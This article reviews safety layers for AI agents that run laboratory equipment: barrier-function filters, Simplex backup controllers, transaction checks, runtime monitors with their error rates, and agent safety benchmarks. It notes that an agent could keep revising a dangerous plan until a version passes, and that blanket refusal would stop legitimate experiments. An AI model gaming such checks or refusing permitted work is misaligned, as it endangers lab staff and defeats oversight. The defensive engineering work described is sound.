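Without the filter, the vessel would go from 80 °C to 90 °C in 3 minutes 20 seconds and keep heating. With it, the contents reach 86.3 °C after 10 minutes and 89.5 °C after 30. They never quite reach 90 °C, which is a problem if the recipe requires exactly that temperature. *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2025) analyses more awkward cases, in which the filter keeps a system safe but makes it settle away from its goal or cycle indefinitely, so an experiment would not finish.

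The constant $\gamma$ determines how early the filter intervenes. With $\gamma = 0.5$, the request for 3 °C a minute would pass unchanged up to 84 °C. *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (Wabersich, Berkel and colleagues, 2025) presents a filter for industrial systems in which one such parameter sets how aggressively the filter intervenes.

If each temperature reading reaches the filter two minutes late and the contents are warming at 1 °C a minute, they are already at 82 °C when the filter receives a reading of 80 °C. The delay therefore reduces the margin by 2 °C. An engineer can allow for this by setting $h = 88 - T$, which lowers the permitted rate at a reading of 80 °C to 0.8 °C a minute.

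The delayed filter still keeps this model vessel below 90 °C with $\gamma = 0.1$, but not with $\gamma = 0.5$. At the higher value, if the vessel starts at a steady 80 °C and the agent keeps requesting a rise of 3 °C a minute, the contents reach 93 °C before the filter, acting on late readings, stops the heating.

A real agent usually sends a set-point instead of a heating rate, so the filter has to work next to the instrument controller, where it can limit each adjustment. *Safe-SDL* places the filter there, on dedicated hardware with verified firmware. Many commercial heaters accept only a set-point, so the laboratory would have to build a filter that raises the set-point in small steps.

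### Heating through a jacket

The barrier condition is useful only if the command changes $dh/dt$ directly. When a jacket heats the contents, it doesn't. Let $T_j$ be the jacket's temperature and let $u$ now heat or cool the jacket, with the same numbers as before:

$$\frac{dT}{dt} = 0.1\,(T_j - T), \qquad \frac{dT_j}{dt} = u$$

Then $dh/dt = -0.1\,(T_j - T)$, which doesn't contain $u$, so no command from the agent or the filter can change whether the condition holds at a given moment.

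*Control Barrier Functions for Systems with High Relative Degree* (2019) defines a constraint's relative degree as the number of times one has to differentiate it before the command appears. The relative degree was one in the first vessel model and is two with a jacket. The reactor formula in *Safe-SDL* treats cooling as acting directly on the contents, so it doesn't cover a jacket with its own temperature.

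A higher-order barrier function deals with this by treating the first condition as a new constraint and applying the method again:

$$\psi_1 = \frac{dh}{dt} + \gamma_1 h \ge 0, \qquad \frac{d\psi_1}{dt} + \gamma_2 \psi_1 \ge 0$$

The second inequality does contain $u$. With both constants at 0.2 per minute, the first inequality becomes $T + T_j \le 180$, and the second becomes

$$u \le 0.2\,(180 - T - T_j) - 0.1\,(T_j - T)$$

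If the contents are at 80 °C, the jacket may therefore be no hotter than 100 °C. A jacket at 90 °C may still warm by up to 1 °C a minute, but a jacket at 100 °C must cool by at least 2 °C a minute. The filter now responds to the heat stored in the jacket before that heat reaches the contents.

The guarantee covers fewer starting states, though. *High-Order Matrix Control Barrier Functions* (2026) notes that it holds only where all the constraints in the chain are satisfied at once. The vessel with a 130 °C jacket satisfies $h \ge 0$ but not $\psi_1 \ge 0$. For that vessel, the formula requires cooling of 11 °C a minute, but the jacket's maximum is 5 °C a minute.

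The quadratic program has no solution when the safety constraints conflict with the actuator limits. *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) studies these conflicts and derives tests that can rule them out in advance for a class of simple models. Two safety constraints can also conflict with each other, for example if a pressure limit requires an open vent and a containment limit requires a closed one.

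The vessel won't always overheat when the filter has no solution. With the contents at 40 °C and the jacket at 140 °C, the formula requires cooling at 10 °C a minute, but 5 °C a minute would hold the peak to about 85 °C. Either way, the designer has to decide beforehand what the equipment does when the filter finds no permitted command.

### A simple controller in reserve

One option is to keep a second controller ready. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes a design in which a monitor switches control of the equipment between a high-performance controller without safety guarantees and a simple safe controller. Engineers first proposed Simplex to test new controllers on safety-critical systems.

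*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) applies the design to controllers built on large AI models and describes it as separating capability from authority. The AI controller proposes actions, but it controls the equipment only while the monitor allows it.

For the vessel, the safe controller could be a short fixed program that stops the feed, applies full cooling and keeps the stirrer running. It can't make the product, but it doesn't need to, and it is short enough that engineers have a realistic chance of verifying it.

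The monitor has to switch while the safe controller can still succeed. It can do this by repeatedly simulating the safe controller from the current state and switching when the predicted peak gets close to the limit. In the jacket model, with the contents at 80 °C, full cooling keeps the peak below 90 °C as long as the jacket is no hotter than about 118 °C. The higher-order filter above capped the jacket at 100 °C. Simplex thus lets the agent run the jacket hotter, but it intervenes abruptly and at full power. Hobbs and colleagues also warn of chatter, in which control switches back and forth between the two controllers and wears out the actuators.

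The tutorial opens with a case in which a human controller needed a backup. In May 2016 a student pilot passed out in a tight turn over Arizona, and his F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in under ten seconds. An automatic ground-collision avoidance system then rolled the wings level and pulled up, recovering the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The system had a single recovery manoeuvre, which engineers had verified in advance.

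A chemist may not have an equivalent manoeuvre. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (2021) acknowledges that a provably safe backup can be hard to build, and proposes an unverified backup whose plans the monitor checks during operation, either by simulation or by calculating the states the system could reach. These checks still require a known model of the system, which may not exist for a reaction that nobody has run before.

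Designers also have to decide when the main controller gets control back. Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) write in *Neural Simplex Architecture* that the safe controller in the original Simplex design keeps control permanently, whereas their own version can return it. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish unlatched systems, which return control as soon as the state is safe again, from latched ones, which wait for a separate condition such as a person's approval. A latched design suits an unattended reactor better, because an unlatched one would return the vessel to the same agent, possibly with the same plan, once the temperature dropped.

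### Checking a whole step before it starts

A filter can trim a heating rate, but laboratory work also includes single acts that no later command can undo, such as tipping a reagent into a flask. *Safe-SDL* also notes that the barrier guarantees assume continuous observation and control, whereas an agent issues separate commands and waits for results. It therefore wraps each operation in a transaction, an idea from databases, where a group of changes either completes as a whole or has no effect. The protocol's name, CRUTD, stands for create, read, undergo, test and do:

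1. **Request (create).** The agent states the change it wants, and the software logs the request with the reasoning behind it.
2. **Lock (read).** The software reserves the equipment so that no other process can use it, and records the current sensor readings.
3. **Simulate (undergo).** A digital twin runs the whole path from the present state to the target, because a temperature can spike on the way to an acceptable end point.
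4. **Test.** The software checks the simulated path against the ODD and the safe set, allowing for uncertainty in the model's parameters.
5. **Execute (do).** The software sends the commands and aborts if the readings depart too far from the prediction.
6. **Confirm.** The software checks that the result matches the target and releases the lock.

If validation, execution or confirmation fails, the transaction aborts. The software logs the failure and rolls back what it can. Nothing restarts until someone or something has acknowledged the abort and identified its root cause.

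*Safe-SDL* illustrates the protocol with an example of adding a catalyst. To finish a reaction quickly, the agent issues a command to inject all the catalyst at once. The twin predicts a spike to 300 °C, well beyond what the cooling can handle, so the command fails the test. The software rejects it and prompts the agent to try a slower addition. The agent then proposes adding the catalyst drop by drop over 30 minutes. This plan passes the test, and the temperature stays within bounds.

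The order of the steps matters in this example. A filter that monitored only temperature would have detected no problem until the catalyst was in the vessel, when no command could remove it. But the example also shows some gaps in the protocol.

The first is chemical. Adding a reagent slowly limits how much unreacted material can accumulate, but a reaction doesn't use up its catalyst. If all the reagents are in the vessel from the start, stopping the pump after 10 minutes still leaves a third of the catalyst in the vessel, where it keeps the remaining reagents reacting. The twin should therefore also simulate a cooling failure halfway through the addition.

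Aborting during execution is also a problem, because a reactor can't separate what it has mixed the way a database can restore its old records. In the protocol's published list of states, "executed" or "validated" leads to "aborted" and then to "idle", with no step that brings the vessel to a safe state. A Simplex-style safe controller could add that step.

The timeline also leaves out the root-cause analysis, which is supposed to prevent automatic retries. In it, the software prompts the agent to replan right after the rejection. An overnight run may wait until morning if a person has to do the analysis, but if software does it, the agent may be able to keep revising a dangerous plan until some version passes.

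*Safe-SDL* calls this a documented intervention, but it doesn't name the laboratory, the date or the reaction. The only source it cites for the episode is a general review of laboratory risks, which it uses to support adding the catalyst slowly. The account appears in a discussion of UniLabOS, an operating system for automated laboratories, but none of the four demonstrations described in *UniLabOS* (2025) includes this event. The timeline is therefore best read as an illustration.

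CRUTD has different meanings in the two papers. In *UniLabOS* the letters stand for create, read, update, transfer and delete, which are operations on records of laboratory materials. The system checks a transfer before running it and updates the record only after the devices confirm the movement.

One of the *UniLabOS* demonstrations includes an automatic protective switch on real equipment, a cell that splits water into hydrogen and oxygen. When dissolved solids in the water surged to 1,965 parts per million, software switched the cell from a constant current of 1.5 amps to a constant 1.82 volts to protect its catalyst. The current fell to about 0.69 amps, and the cell returned to its normal mode once the water recovered. This resembles an unlatched Simplex switch, but it responded to a change in water quality and didn't have to override an agent's command.

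### What the guarantees depend on

A barrier function guarantees safety for the modeled system. Hobbs and colleagues state that such guarantees are invalid when the real system deviates significantly from the model.

Suppose the reaction adds 0.5 °C a minute that the first vessel model leaves out. The filter still solves its program correctly every time, but the contents settle at 95 °C. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016) shows that under such disturbances the system stays only within a relaxed version of the safe set. Raising $\gamma$ to 0.5 lowers the final temperature to 91 °C, but a two-minute delay caused an overshoot at that setting.

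If chemists know the most the reaction can add to the heating rate, they can subtract it from the permitted rate, which at 80 °C would leave 0.5 °C a minute. The guarantee from Wabersich and colleagues also assumes that disturbances are bounded. T2 Laboratories couldn't have supplied the right bound, because it didn't know about the second reaction.

The filter also relies on accurate sensor readings. A probe that reads 4 °C low lets the contents settle at 94 °C. If the probe slips out of the liquid and reads 25 °C, the filter permits heating at up to 6.5 °C a minute however hot the vessel is, so the agent's request for 3 °C a minute passes unchanged.

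Finally, the designer chooses which variables to include. The function $h = 90 - T$ ignores unreacted feed, so a barrier condition based on it would allow the dangerous build-up described in the previous section. A barrier condition limits a rate of change, so it can't handle conditions that are simply true or false, such as chemical compatibility as *Safe-SDL* formulates it, an operator's presence, or a signed approval. A discrete check like the one in CRUTD can handle these conditions if the underlying records are right.

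*Safe-SDL* argues that a single failure must get through several independent layers to cause harm. But if the digital twin and the barrier filter use the same thermal model and the same probe, one error in the model or probe can make both fail. A separate probe for the filter and an interlock beneath it would make the layers more independent.

Neither *Safe-SDL* nor *UniLabOS* reports how many unsafe commands its safeguards stopped or missed. *UniLabOS* claims that execution stays within safe bounds even when an agent's plan is flawed, but leaves measuring the agent's reliability to future work. *Safe-SDL* cites poor benchmark results for AI models as evidence that laboratories need such safeguards, but those results don't test whether the safeguards work. It leaves deployment results to later versions. The six metrics it defines for laboratories to track include incidents per hour of operation,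 the share of safe operations wrongly flagged, and the time from detecting a hazard to acting on it, but not the share of unsafe commands that get through.

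## Detecting an exceedance, with error rates

Three numbers describe how well a runtime monitor works. The detection rate is the share of exceedances that raise an alarm, and the false-alarm rate is the share of normal checks that do. The delay is the time from the start of an exceedance to the alarm. Designers can usually improve one of these numbers by making another worse. For example, a monitor that raises an alarm at every check has a detection rate of 100%, but its false-alarm rate is also 100%.

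### Fixed limits and rates of change

The simplest monitor compares a single reading with a limit, such as 90 °C for the contents of the toluene vessel. When the temperature hovers at the limit, sensor noise can switch the alarm on and off many times a minute. Engineers add a deadband, so the alarm starts at 90 °C but clears only below, say, 88 °C. They may also require several high readings in a row before the alarm starts, which adds to the delay.

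A rate-of-change alarm can give earlier warning. If the vessel is at 70 °C and warming by 5 °C a minute, it will reach 90 °C in four minutes at that rate. But noise distorts rates more than levels. If each reading can be wrong by 0.1 °C either way, two readings a second apart can differ by 0.2 °C when the temperature hasn't changed, which looks like a change of 12 °C a minute. Comparing readings a minute apart cuts that error to 0.2 °C a minute, but a sudden rise then takes a minute to show in full.

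A fixed limit also can't distinguish a bad sample from a bad measurement. *La Agente Óptima* (2026) describes a reaction-optimisation campaign that used nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR), which identifies molecules by how their atomic nuclei respond to a magnetic field. An automatic check rejected three runs because the target's peak was too broad, at 0.22 to 0.33 parts per million. Their apparent yields were 25% to 27%. Reruns gave peaks about 0.11 parts per million wide, passed the check, and showed yields of 45% and 49%. The check correctly rejected the spectra, but an agent that abandoned those reaction conditions as a result would have missed a productive region.

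Some monitors adjust their own thresholds as conditions change. *Adaptive Monitoring and Real-World Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems* (2025) tested one on software agents. The monitor detected safety violations in 4.2 seconds on average, with a false positive rate below 1%. Fixed thresholds took 11.7 seconds and had a false positive rate of 4.5%.

*The Price of Self-Calibration* (2026) explains that a threshold that adapts to slow, harmless changes also adapts to slow faults. Suppose a monitor flags the most extreme 1% of recent temperatures while a cooling line becomes blocked over several weeks. Each day's slightly warmer readings become part of the next day's normal range, so the alarm rate stays at 1%.

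In tests on simulated robots in *Streaming Failure Forecasting* (2026), a monitor that updated its threshold after every run flagged only 29% of failing runs, with a false-alarm rate of 0.5%. When it updated only after successful runs, it flagged 94% of failing runs and raised false alarms on 8.2% of successful ones. In a laboratory, someone therefore has to confirm that a run went well before the monitor uses it to update its threshold, and limits that protect people should stay fixed.

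### Heartbeats and stale readings

A heartbeat is a short message that a device or program sends at regular intervals. If several don't arrive, the monitor treats the connection as lost. *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues, 2026) uses heartbeats on the computer that runs a liquid chromatography–mass spectrometry (LC-MS) instrument, which separates a mixture and then measures the masses of its components. The service that provides the heartbeats also lets one session reserve the instrument so that another can't send it conflicting commands.

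During a real campaign, the software checks refused or deferred 12 of the agent's 465 tool calls. Two refusals came from conflicting reservations, and three stopped the agent from queuing the same sample twice. A thermometer could not have detected these procedural errors. The counts show that the checks operate in practice, but calculating a detection rate would require knowing how many requests should have been refused.

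A heartbeat shows only that the program sending it is running. If a probe fails and its driver keeps returning the last stored value, the monitor may receive a message on time that contains an hour-old temperature. The time stamp should therefore record when the probe took the reading, not when the message arrived. Real readings from a sensitive probe also vary in the last digit, so 60 identical values in a row are suspicious.

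The record needs to show when a reading has failed. In *Unmodeled states and uncertain action outcomes in agentic scanning tunneling microscopy*, Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2026) built software that takes the relevant measurements after each command to the microscope and gives them to the agent. If a measurement fails, the software logs the failure.

### Comparing a reading with something else

Two probes in the same liquid should agree. If each has random errors with a standard deviation of 0.5 °C, the difference between their readings has a standard deviation of about 0.7 °C and exceeds a limit of 2 °C in roughly 0.5% of checks, even when both probes work. With a check every 10 seconds, that is about 40 false alarms a day. Requiring three disagreements in a row delays detection by 20 seconds and reduces the false alarms to about one in three years, if successive errors are independent. They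 often aren't, because a probe that reads high now will probably still read high in 10 seconds.

If two probes disagree, their readings also don't show which one is wrong. A third probe allows a majority vote, but three probes in the same pocket of badly stirred liquid will all give the same wrong temperature. Using a different method of measurement gives better protection. In Chemistry World's *AI robots work together to perform autonomous synthesis and analysis*, Andrew Cooper of the University of Liverpool, whose team built a laboratory with mobile robots, says they use NMR and LC-MS together because it is easy to get false positives and false negatives when relying on one method.

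A monitor can also compare a reading with a prediction. The difference, called the residual, may be too small to stand out at any one moment, so engineers add it up over time. A common method is the cumulative sum:

$$S_n = \max(0,\ S_{n-1} + r_n - k)$$

Here $r_n$ is the latest residual, and $k$ is an allowance for ordinary error. The alarm starts when $S_n$ reaches a chosen limit. Suppose a model predicts that the vessel will warm by 2 °C each minute, but a reaction missing from the model makes it warm by 2.5 °C, so the residual is 0.5 °C a minute. With $k = 0.25$ and a limit of 1.5, $S_n$ grows by 0.25 each minute and the alarm starts after six minutes. If the extra heating began at 70 °C, the vessel is at 85 °C when the alarm starts. A fixed alarm at 90 °C would start two minutes later.

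A residual shows that the equipment's behavior differs from the model's prediction, but not why. In another of their liquid-handling tests, Delley and colleagues asked an agent to dilute dyes in 11 steps, halving the concentration each time. For three of the four dyes, each step reduced the concentration by a factor of only about 1.4 to 1.5. If an error of that size persisted through all 11 steps, the last sample would be roughly 30 times too concentrated.

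The agent noticed the discrepancy after the plate had gone through the reader, and suggested poor mixing as the cause. A person then watched the side-view video and found two causes. Dense dye was collecting at the bottom of the wells, where the tips were drawing it up again, and some tips were pressing against the well floor, which partly blocked them. Raising the tips by 1.5 millimetres and mixing across the full depth brought the factor to between 1.92 and 1.99.

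### Cameras

A camera can record problems that don't change a temperature reading, such as a spill, a bubble or a plate that is the wrong way round. *Vibe synthesis* (2026) describes an agent that identified a milky suspension in an image after a reaction and inferred that the solid could block the tubing and pump. It gave an instruction to add ethanol, and the liquid turned clear. In the next step, another agent spotted an emulsion that would not separate into layers.

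These episodes show that images can be useful, but a few successes don't establish a miss rate. Clear liquid on a clear surface is hard to see, condensation can look like a leak, and a robot arm may block the view at a critical moment. A camera test should include these conditions and many images in which nothing is wrong.

### Scores for unfamiliar data

Out-of-distribution detection measures how unlike past normal data a new observation is. One standard score is the squared Mahalanobis distance:

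$$d^2 = (x - \mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}(x - \mu)$$

The vector $x$ holds the current readings, $\mu$ holds their normal averages, and $\Sigma$ describes how they usually vary together. Suppose the vessel normally needs 40% heater power to stay at 80 °C. Readings of 80 °C and 10% power might each fall within their usual range, but the combination is unusual. It could mean the reaction is supplying the rest of the heat.

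More elaborate versions use neural networks to compress the readings before scoring them. *Online Monitoring Framework for Automotive Time Series Data using JEPA Embeddings* (2026) found that one such method detected 23.4% of anomalies in vehicle data at a false-alarm rate of 1%, and 52.9% at 5%.

A monitor that detects unfamiliar behavior can also raise alarms when nothing is wrong. *Blind to What They Can Fix* (2026) tested a general monitor on software programs. The monitor recorded the normal range of many simple statistics over 20 runs of each program and raised an alarm when one of them left its range. Its structural statistics flagged 94% of failing cases, but also 71% of cases in which the program was still working. Only 2.6% of unchanged runs triggered an alarm. The monitor therefore detected changes well but was poor at distinguishing harmful changes from harmless ones. This is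 a problem in a research laboratory, where each new reagent is a deliberate change.

Setting a threshold also takes more normal runs than many laboratories have. If the threshold is the highest score among $n$ comparable normal runs, the next normal run exceeds it with probability $1/(n+1)$. With five runs, that probability is 17%, so *Streaming Failure Forecasting* could not set a threshold with a 10% false-alarm rate from its five calibration runs on a real robot. A 10% rate requires at least nine runs and a 1% rate at least 99, all of the same procedure under the same conditions. In the paper's simulations, the false-alarm rate rose to between 19% and 37% when conditions drifted in several ways.

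### Tests on laboratory equipment

*BaseCamp* (2026) evaluated an AI agent that checks DNA-sequencing batches for compromised results, even when every processing step has finished normally. The test used past runs in which experts had later found and diagnosed anomalies. For one class of anomaly, the agent detected 91% of cases, and 88% of its alarms were correct. It ranked the right diagnosis first in 83% of cases. The median time from the end of a batch to detection was under an hour, whereas people had historically taken six days to discover such problems. A note beside the agent's sample output describes the values in that output as illustrative placeholders, so the results need independent confirmation.

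*Model Hardware Standard*, a blog post by the company noze, describes pilots of an interface that the AI company Anthropic developed for laboratory instruments. In one, Carnegie Mellon University induced six faults on physical equipment: a missing plate, a rotated plate, a busy plate reader, a disconnected camera, an unreachable device and an active emergency stop. The system blocked all six before any device moved. With only six trials, the true detection rate could still be as low as 61% at 95% confidence. The post gives no false-alarm rate.

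Liu and colleagues did not induce any faults in the LC-MS campaign. The agent flagged two of 28 wells (the small cups in a sample plate) as possible failed sample transfers, and neither produced usable data. It flagged a third as a low-quality draw. Organic chemists confirmed its failure assignments. This evidence from a real instrument is encouraging, but two or three failures are too few to estimate a useful detection rate.

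### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose a monitor makes 10,000 checks, and 10 of them coincide with a real exceedance. It detects 95% of exceedances and raises a false alarm in 1% of normal checks. It therefore produces 9.5 true alarms on average and about 100 false ones, so only about 9% of its alarms are real. With $p$ for the share of checks that are real exceedances, $d$ for the detection rate and $f$ for the false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that are real is

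$$\frac{d\,p}{d\,p + f\,(1-p)}$$

The false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.1% for half the alarms to be real. Improving detection to 100% would hardly change the share of alarms that are real.

The last column below applies the same calculation to the published figures, assuming for every monitor that one check or run in 1,000 is a real exceedance. Failures were much more frequent in the studies' own tests. *RESCUE* (2026) used simulated robots to test a monitor that raises an alarm when a task has stopped progressing.

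| Monitor | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 95% | 1% | 9% |
| Software programs, *Blind to What They Can Fix* | 94% | 2.6% | 3.5% |
| Vehicle data, *Online Monitoring Framework for Automotive Time Series Data using JEPA Embeddings* | 23.4% | 1% | 2.3% |
| Same vehicle monitor, more sensitive | 52.9% | 5% | 1.0% |
| Simulated robots, *RESCUE* | 87.9% | 7.25% | 1.2% |
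| Simulated robots, *Streaming Failure Forecasting* | 94.1% | 8.2% | 1.1% |

The 88% figure from *BaseCamp* depends on the base rate too. If half the runs in its test had been anomalous, the agent's false-alarm rate would have been about 12%. In routine work with one anomalous run in 100, only about 7% of the same agent's alarms would be real.

Refineries and chemical plants have dealt with this problem for decades. ISA-18.2, the International Society of Automation's standard on managing alarms, treats an alarm as a signal that requires a timely response from an operator. Signals that require no response belong in a log. For each alarm, the plant records the likely cause, the consequence of ignoring it, the correct response and the time available. EEMUA 191, an alarm guide from an association of industrial equipment users, suggests that an operator should receive no more than about one alarm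 every 10 minutes on average in steady conditions.

If the monitor in the worked example checks every 10 seconds, 10,000 checks take about 28 hours and produce an alarm roughly every 15 minutes. That rate is within the EEMUA guideline, which is for an operator awake at a console. A scientist on call at home would get more than 30 calls in an eight-hour night. Ten such monitors would produce an alarm roughly every 90 seconds, which exceeds the guideline even for a control room.

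### One threshold or several responses

With 9.5 true alarms for every 100 false ones, responding to an alarm is worthwhile if the harm it prevents when the alarm is true is more than about 10 times the harm it does when the alarm is false. Pausing a feed for a minute to prevent a runaway reaction easily meets this threshold, but dumping the batch into cold solvent may not.

*RESCUE* made a similar calculation for its robots. Intervening on the monitor's alarms would have been worthwhile only if the false-alarm rate were at most 1.01%, but the actual rate was 7.25%. The target rate was 5%, which is normal for a detector but far too high for that intervention.

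A laboratory can therefore start with a minor response and reserve more disruptive ones for alarms that persist. For the vessel, the first alarm could pause the feed and trigger a check with a separate sensor. If that sensor has the same error rates and its errors are independent, about nine real alarms and one false alarm remain, so the operator gets 10 calls instead of 109. However, the two checks together miss about one exceedance in 10, compared with one in 20 for the first check alone. The response to a fast hazard shouldn't wait for the second check, and the interlock should never depend on it.

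Data analysis can also have graded responses. In *Autonomous adaptive spectral analysis with an LLM agent for self-driving laboratories* (2026), an agent supervises a fixed script that extracts an optical property from each spectrum. The agent can accept the result, make an adjustment within set bounds, or return no value. The paper suggests that people could review these exceptions later, so the campaign doesn't stop for each one. Delayed review works when a wrong value only wastes a measurement, but it would be unsuitable if the next step heated a vessel based on that value.

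A barrier function also responds gradually, lowering the permitted heating rate as the temperature nears the limit. An agent's own judgement that it should stop can add another layer of protection, but the error rate of that judgement has to be measured in separate tests.

### Exceedances that the sensors cannot register

If two different conditions produce identical readings, no monitor that uses only those readings can separate them. Better software doesn't help.

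An agent's checks can miss a by-product that has the same mass as the target. Suppose a starting material has two nitrogen atoms, and an acid can attach to either. The target has the acid attached to one nitrogen, but the reaction happens at the other. Both products contain the same atoms, so they have the same mass. The temperature and pressure stay normal, the robot dispenses the right volumes, and the mass spectrometer finds the expected mass. The agent records a success and may plan its next ten experiments around the wrong molecule.

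*onepot CORE* (2026), which describes an automated synthesis laboratory, acknowledges this risk. The laboratory's mass spectrometer measures mass only to about one unit, so it can't distinguish isomers (molecules with the same atoms in a different arrangement) or other molecules of nearly equal mass. The laboratory favours reactions that should give a single main product. It also checked 24 of its products by NMR, and all 24 were consistent with the expected structure, which still allows a true misidentification rate of up to about 12% at 95% confidence. For one of the 24, LC-MS showed a single peak, so the purity was assumed to be 100%, but NMR detected what was probably leftover starting material and put the purity at 95.4%.

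A more precise mass spectrometer can help separate formulas with similar masses, but not isomers, which have identical masses. *FACET* (2026) tested software that works out molecular formulas from spectra. The software ranked the wrong formula first for 310 of 2,194 spectra, and in 276 of those cases the right and wrong formulas were too close in mass for the measurement to separate. Breaking molecules apart and measuring the fragments can help distinguish isomers, but there may be many candidates. *Google научила ИИ определять молекулы по масс-спектрам с точностью 97%* (2026), a Russian news report on a Google DeepMind system, describes one formula with 845 possible isomers in a public database. The system found the right one, but according to the report, some close isomers and mirror-image molecules still need another technique, such as NMR.

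Data from the existing instrument sometimes contain overlooked evidence of a problem. About 1.1% of carbon atoms are the heavier isotope carbon-13, so an ion with 14 carbons should have a second peak, one mass unit higher, at about 15% of the main peak's height. In the weakest samples from Liu and colleagues, the isotope ratios did not fit the 14-carbon product. The mismatch revealed a carbon-rich impurity that left the column at the same time as the product, so the agent reported its product measurements as upper limits. This check would not have detected an isomer of the product, because an isomer has the same number of carbons.

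Hidden conditions can also be mechanical. In the microscope study, the motor that moves the tip across the sample had jammed, and the tip moved only about 6.5 nanometres after commands for 6,000 steps. The log recorded the commands but not the distance, which the researchers later worked out from the positions of impurities in the images. In a separate test, an operator deliberately bent the tip. The agent noticed strange current spikes but never identified the bent tip, and Cheng and colleagues say the available observations may not have been enough to do so. A laser locked to the wrong mode can similarly give a steady signal that looks normal.

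To catch the same-mass by-product, a laboratory could send the first product of every new reaction to NMR before the agent builds on it. The extra measurement helps only if it is interpreted correctly. In Chemistry World's *New analysis raises doubts over autonomous lab's materials 'discoveries'* (2024), critics of A-Lab argued that its automated analysis of X-ray data had misidentified some products. They said its predictions assumed ordered crystals, and that two-thirds of the predicted materials were ordered versions of compounds already known to be disordered.

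### Faults that nobody thought to inject

A fault-injection test measures a monitor's detection rate only for the kinds of fault that the testers listed. Suppose a monitor detects 95% of those faults, but 20% of real exceedances come from unlisted kinds. If it detects none of the unlisted kinds, its overall detection rate is 76%. The test can't measure what share of real exceedances come from unlisted kinds, or how many of those the monitor detects.

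A high average detection rate can hide poor detection of particular faults, even known ones. *Runtime Anomaly Detection for Drones* (2025) combined fixed rules with learned models and detected 93.84% of anomalies on average, but only 68% of actuator faults. The paper attributes the lower figure to a loss of throttle that was too mild to stand out during parts of the flight. The learned models alone had few false positives, at 0.58%, but detected very little in two of the fault sets. A laboratory should therefore inject weak and slowly growing faults as well as sudden ones, and report results for each kind separately. It can also leave one kind out while tuning the monitor, then test on it. This gives only some indication of how the monitor would handle unforeseen faults, because someone had to think of the fault that was left out.

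A list of real past failures avoids invented ones, but it includes only those that someone eventually noticed. Checks on the results are also incomplete. *PACE-SIMS* (2026), on an agent that ran a surface-analysis instrument, concluded that applying coded acceptance criteria after every measurement would have handled much of the session's routine variation, but not every contingency.

UA.News' *Google and Molecule.one use AI to find a chemical reaction* describes a fault that both people and software missed. An AI system planned 384 experiments, chemists adjusted the plan, and a robotic laboratory ran the experiments. The expected reaction did not happen, and chemists later found that two ingredients present in nearly all the experiments were incompatible. If the same people and software had listed the faults to inject, they would probably have left out that pair.

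## Tests of whether AI agents respect limits and know when to stop

An agent may notice a problem that no monitor was built to detect, such as two incompatible ingredients in its own plan. Tests of the agent itself can show how reliably it does so, but they often merge four abilities. For the toluene vessel, these would be:

- Naming a hazard. When someone asks what could go wrong, the agent answers that unreacted feed may build up.
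- Obeying a stated limit. The agent keeps the contents at or below 90 °C even though a hotter reaction would finish sooner.
- Noticing that a limit no longer fits. Someone replaces the toluene with tetrahydrofuran, which boils at 66 °C, and the agent recognises that 90 °C is now too high.
- Asking for help at the right time. The agent calls the operator early enough for her to act, and doesn't call about every flicker in a reading.

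An agent can have one of these abilities without the others. For example, an agent that can give the correct boiling point of tetrahydrofuran may still heat the solvent to 90 °C because its instructions allow that temperature.

### Question sets

*LabSafety Bench* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2024) tested how well 19 models can name hazards. It has 765 multiple-choice questions, 133 of them with images, and 404 written scenarios. For each scenario, the model has to list the hazards or predict consequences, and its answer is scored against a reference answer.

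GPT-4o did best on the text-only multiple-choice questions, answering 86.55% correctly. Listing hazards was harder, and no model reached 70%. The models did worst on hazards from improper operation, averaging 52.91%, compared with 70.31% for the most common hazards. This is a poor result for models meant to operate equipment. Giving the models reference text often lowered their scores.

GPT-4o-mini scored highest at listing hazards (67.85%), largely because its lists were longer and so had more chances to match the reference. When Zhou and colleagues made every model list the same number of hazards, GPT-4o and o3-mini scored higher. A laboratory agent could similarly catch more hazards by raising an alarm at every check, without being any better at recognizing them.

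*SoSBench* (Jiang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) instead measured whether models refuse to help with misuse. The team wrote 3,000 harmful requests, 500 each in chemistry, biology, medicine, pharmacology, physics and psychology. They started from substances and concepts that regulations class as hazardous, used a language model to vary the requests, and favoured versions that small, weakly protected models answered harmfully. GPT-5 judged whether each answer, including its own, violated a usage policy. The team chose it as the judge because it agreed best with human annotators.

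| Model | Share of answers that violated policy |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, with reasoning | 10.6% |
| GPT-5 | 20.4% |
| GPT-4o | 38.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 50.3% |
| ChemDFM, specialised in chemistry | 59.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 84.9% |

Newer models often did better, but GPT-4.1 did worse than the older GPT-4o. The specialised models that Jiang and colleagues tested were no safer than general ones, so a laboratory that chooses a model for its knowledge of chemistry may not get a safer one.

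An agent with a low violation rate may still operate a reactor unsafely. It can refuse to explain how to make an explosive and still overheat a legitimate reaction. Every request in the set is harmful, so a model that refused everything would get a perfect score. The set therefore can't measure needless refusals, which would stop experiments in a laboratory.

### A simulated X-ray microscope

*Agentic self-driving microscopy benchmarks support qualification but do not necessarily generalize* (Johnson and Abshire, 2026) covers 53 tasks, 105 agent configurations and 1,949 runs. Johnson and Abshire work for the microscope maker ZEISS. Most of their tests used a simulator, which let agents act without putting an instrument at risk. It accepted the same commands as the company's X-ray microscopes, and some runs used the real machines. The study appeared in August 2026, but the newest models it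 covers, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, date from late 2025.

The tasks ranged from moving one axis to complete workflows with set-up, imaging, analysis and a safe shutdown. A run passed only if it met every condition for its task. Depending on the task, these could include a correct measurement, the use of particular tools, and limits on time, model calls and tool calls. Almost every working configuration passed many single-action tasks, but most failed several long workflows.

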